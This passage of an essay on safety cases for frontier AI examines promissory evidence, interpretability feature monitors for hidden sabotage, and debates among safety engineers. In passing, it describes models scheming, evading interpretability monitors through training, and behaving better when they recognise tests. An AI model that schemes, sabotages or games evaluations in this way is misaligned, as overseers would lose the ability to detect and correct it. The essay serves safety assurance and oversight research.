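The question about training has no close equivalent in aviation, because an aircraft does not adapt to its inspectors, whereas a model may if training rewards it for passing the inspection. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer test this directly by training a copy of the model to evade the interpretability tool. If evasion proves easy, the developer has to show that ordinary training did not produce it by accident. Anthropic's mistaken first answer to METR about training pressure on written reasoning shows that a company may not know its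 training history well enough to do this from memory.

An independent reviewer is not much use without access to the unfinished parts, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod handover shows. The reviewer needs to see the complete list of open items and have the authority to refuse approval.

The next table applies the questions to the exploration guarantee in the debate sketch, and to the feature monitor and the test for missing features in Grosse's interpretability sketch. Both sketches describe imaginary developers, so the answers about dates, decisions and reviewers are ones a real developer could reasonably give.

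| Question | Exploration guarantee | Feature monitor | Missing-feature test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What would it show? | Neither debater could gain more than a stated amount of reward from strategies it left untried | The model cannot carry out serious sabotage without setting off an alarm | The autoencoder had enough data to learn the feature behind any harmful behaviour |
| How far demonstrated? | Early ideas; simple checks have caught models built to under-explore | Companies run activation monitors, but nobody has shown that they catch hidden sabotage | An experimental design with imagined results |
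| What counts as failure? | A better opponent or a trusted model finds more reward than the stated amount | A test model completes its sabotage with no alarm, or false alarms exceed the limit | A behaviour takes hold after too few examples for the autoencoder to learn it |
| By when? | Before the agent starts work, and after each retraining | Before release, and after each update | Before anyone relies on the monitor |
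| What if it fails? | The company has no limit on the agent's error rate and does not use it for this work | The company withholds the model or confines it | The company stops treating the monitor's silence as evidence of safety |
| Trained against the measure? | Partly, since training pursues the same reward that the guarantee uses | The sketch forbids it, but staff could change the training after seeing alarms | Not directly, though the result is useful only if the ban holds |
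| Who checks? | People who did not train the debaters, with access to the weights and the judge | An outside team that builds the test models | A team that plants behaviours without telling the people who train the autoencoder |

The missing-feature test scores best on definition. It compares two counts of training examples, and researchers already know how to plant behaviours and train autoencoders. On Clymer and colleagues' scale, its practicality might be moderate, given the cost of running it at full size. Its maximum strength is weak, because a good result would remove only one reason to distrust the monitor.

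The developer should still run the missing-feature test early. Suppose it takes 2 weeks, a full validation of the monitor takes 20, and each has a 40% chance of ending the project. Running the short test first gives an expected time of 2 + 0.6 × 20, or 14 weeks, compared with 20 + 0.6 × 2, or about 21 weeks, for the reverse order. Barrett and colleagues advise weighing the effort against the chance that a doubt is justified, which also puts the short test first.

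The exploration guarantee is also well defined, because of the theorem about debate, but it is probably not very practical, since nobody can measure missed reward as precisely as the theorem requires. The feature monitor is more practical, because its parts exist and run on real models, but the claim it has to support is less well defined. That claim depends on what counts as serious sabotage and on test models that may not resemble the real threat.

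Clear answers to all seven questions would make a good research proposal, but they would not raise confidence in the model before anyone ran the test. Reviewers of a deployment case can therefore remove every promissory node and check whether the top claim still follows. In the sketches that the three nodes come from, the top claim does not follow without them.

### Objections from safety engineers

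Feakins and colleagues make the more basic objection that safety cases for frontier AI do not, in important respects, use the same methods as safety cases in other industries. Advocates usually point to the long use of safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and elsewhere, but that history supports the AI version only if the methods are the same.

Some of their examples concern how AI researchers build the arguments. The cyber template, for instance, places evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A reader can inspect existing evidence and supply the missing argument, but if the evidence is promissory, the reader has no result to inspect either.

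Feakins and colleagues want developers to start with risk management, which means listing the hazards, removing those they can, reducing the rest, and recording what risk remains and who accepts it. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the developer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer that promises a feature monitor, describing it as feasible and valuable, but releases a model without one has therefore given reason to think that the model's risks are higher than they need to be.

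Their approach still requires judging weak evidence. To illustrate risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But if the models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests, the remaining risk could be much larger than 1%, and a hazard log would not show this.

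Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Clymer and colleagues about "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues, who credit the idea to Haddon-Cave, want outside experts to write an argument that the system is dangerous. Regulators would read it alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears two sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

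This history counts less against a rival document by outside experts than it seems to. Haddon-Cave recommended that the military rename its safety cases "risk cases", write them in-house and keep them short. The UK Military Aviation Authority's presentation *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) lists four of the 84 recommendations as rejected, and the only one on this subject is the change of name. A rival document by outside experts is a different idea, closer to the counter-cases of Assurance 2.0. It would suit promissory evidence well, because its writers would have a strong incentive to point out missing results.

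Researchers also disagree about whether to set fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues would turn parts of safety cases into hard standards where possible, like the aviation requirement that a navigation system locate an aircraft to within 10 nautical miles. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist to give developers flexibility in how they meet a goal. A ban on deployment cases that depend on promised evidence would be a hard standard, but it would largely avoid this objection because developers could still use any method that works.

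### Whether safety cases distort judgment

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that safety cases are the right tool. He has argued that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also thinks that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's judgment.

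Haddon-Cave's experience supports the worry about judgment. Among a dozen faults he found in military safety cases was that of "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which writers argued that an aircraft was safe without examining what might make it unsafe. These writers also tended to produce the answer that the customer or designer wanted. Promissory evidence could make this worse, because a writer who needs a particular conclusion can always describe a future method that would establish it.

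Feakins and colleagues regard Greenblatt's criticism as close to their own. They say that in established practice, a safety case is meant to bring together evidence about risk throughout development, so a developer does not have to choose between the two. Haddon-Cave also defends the method, telling the nuclear engineers that safety cases had become part of the problem in some fields but were "invaluable" when used properly.

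That defence is weaker against the point about low odds. A developer can follow good practice and still have no high-assurance argument. It then has to delay, accept more risk or claim more than it knows. Greenblatt's preference for collecting evidence suits a formal safety case less well than it suits a document like Anthropic's pilot report, which only described the existing risk.

### Gaps in diagrams and gaps in prose

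The best argument for sketches is that they expose gaps that ordinary prose hides. A company can write that it "will use interpretability to check for deception" and most readers will pass over the sentence. An author who has to place that check in a tree must state which claim it supports, which raises questions about missing features, false alarms and long sessions. Feakins and colleagues say that one purpose of their example argument is to find such gaps. Anthropic's work on its pilot report exposed gaps in the same way.

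Diagrams can hide gaps too. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about an "illusion of pictures", in which complex coloured charts make both authors and readers overconfident. Kelly also describes developers who claim in a safety case diagram that they have dealt acceptably with every hazard, and cite a log that does not fully support the claim. Barrett and colleagues, however, recommend pictures over text for telling executives how much confidence a case deserves, since many executives have little technical background.

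The Nimrod case limits what either side can claim. BAE Systems had recorded the fatal hazard as open, but this did not help because the people who signed off the case did not know how many hazards were still open. A sketch works when researchers read it closely to decide what to work on next. An executive approving a release may see only a summary, so the summary should list every promissory node by name. The diagram could also mark those nodes with their own symbol, as Goal Structuring Notation does for undeveloped goals, so that readers do not mistake a planned test for a finished one.
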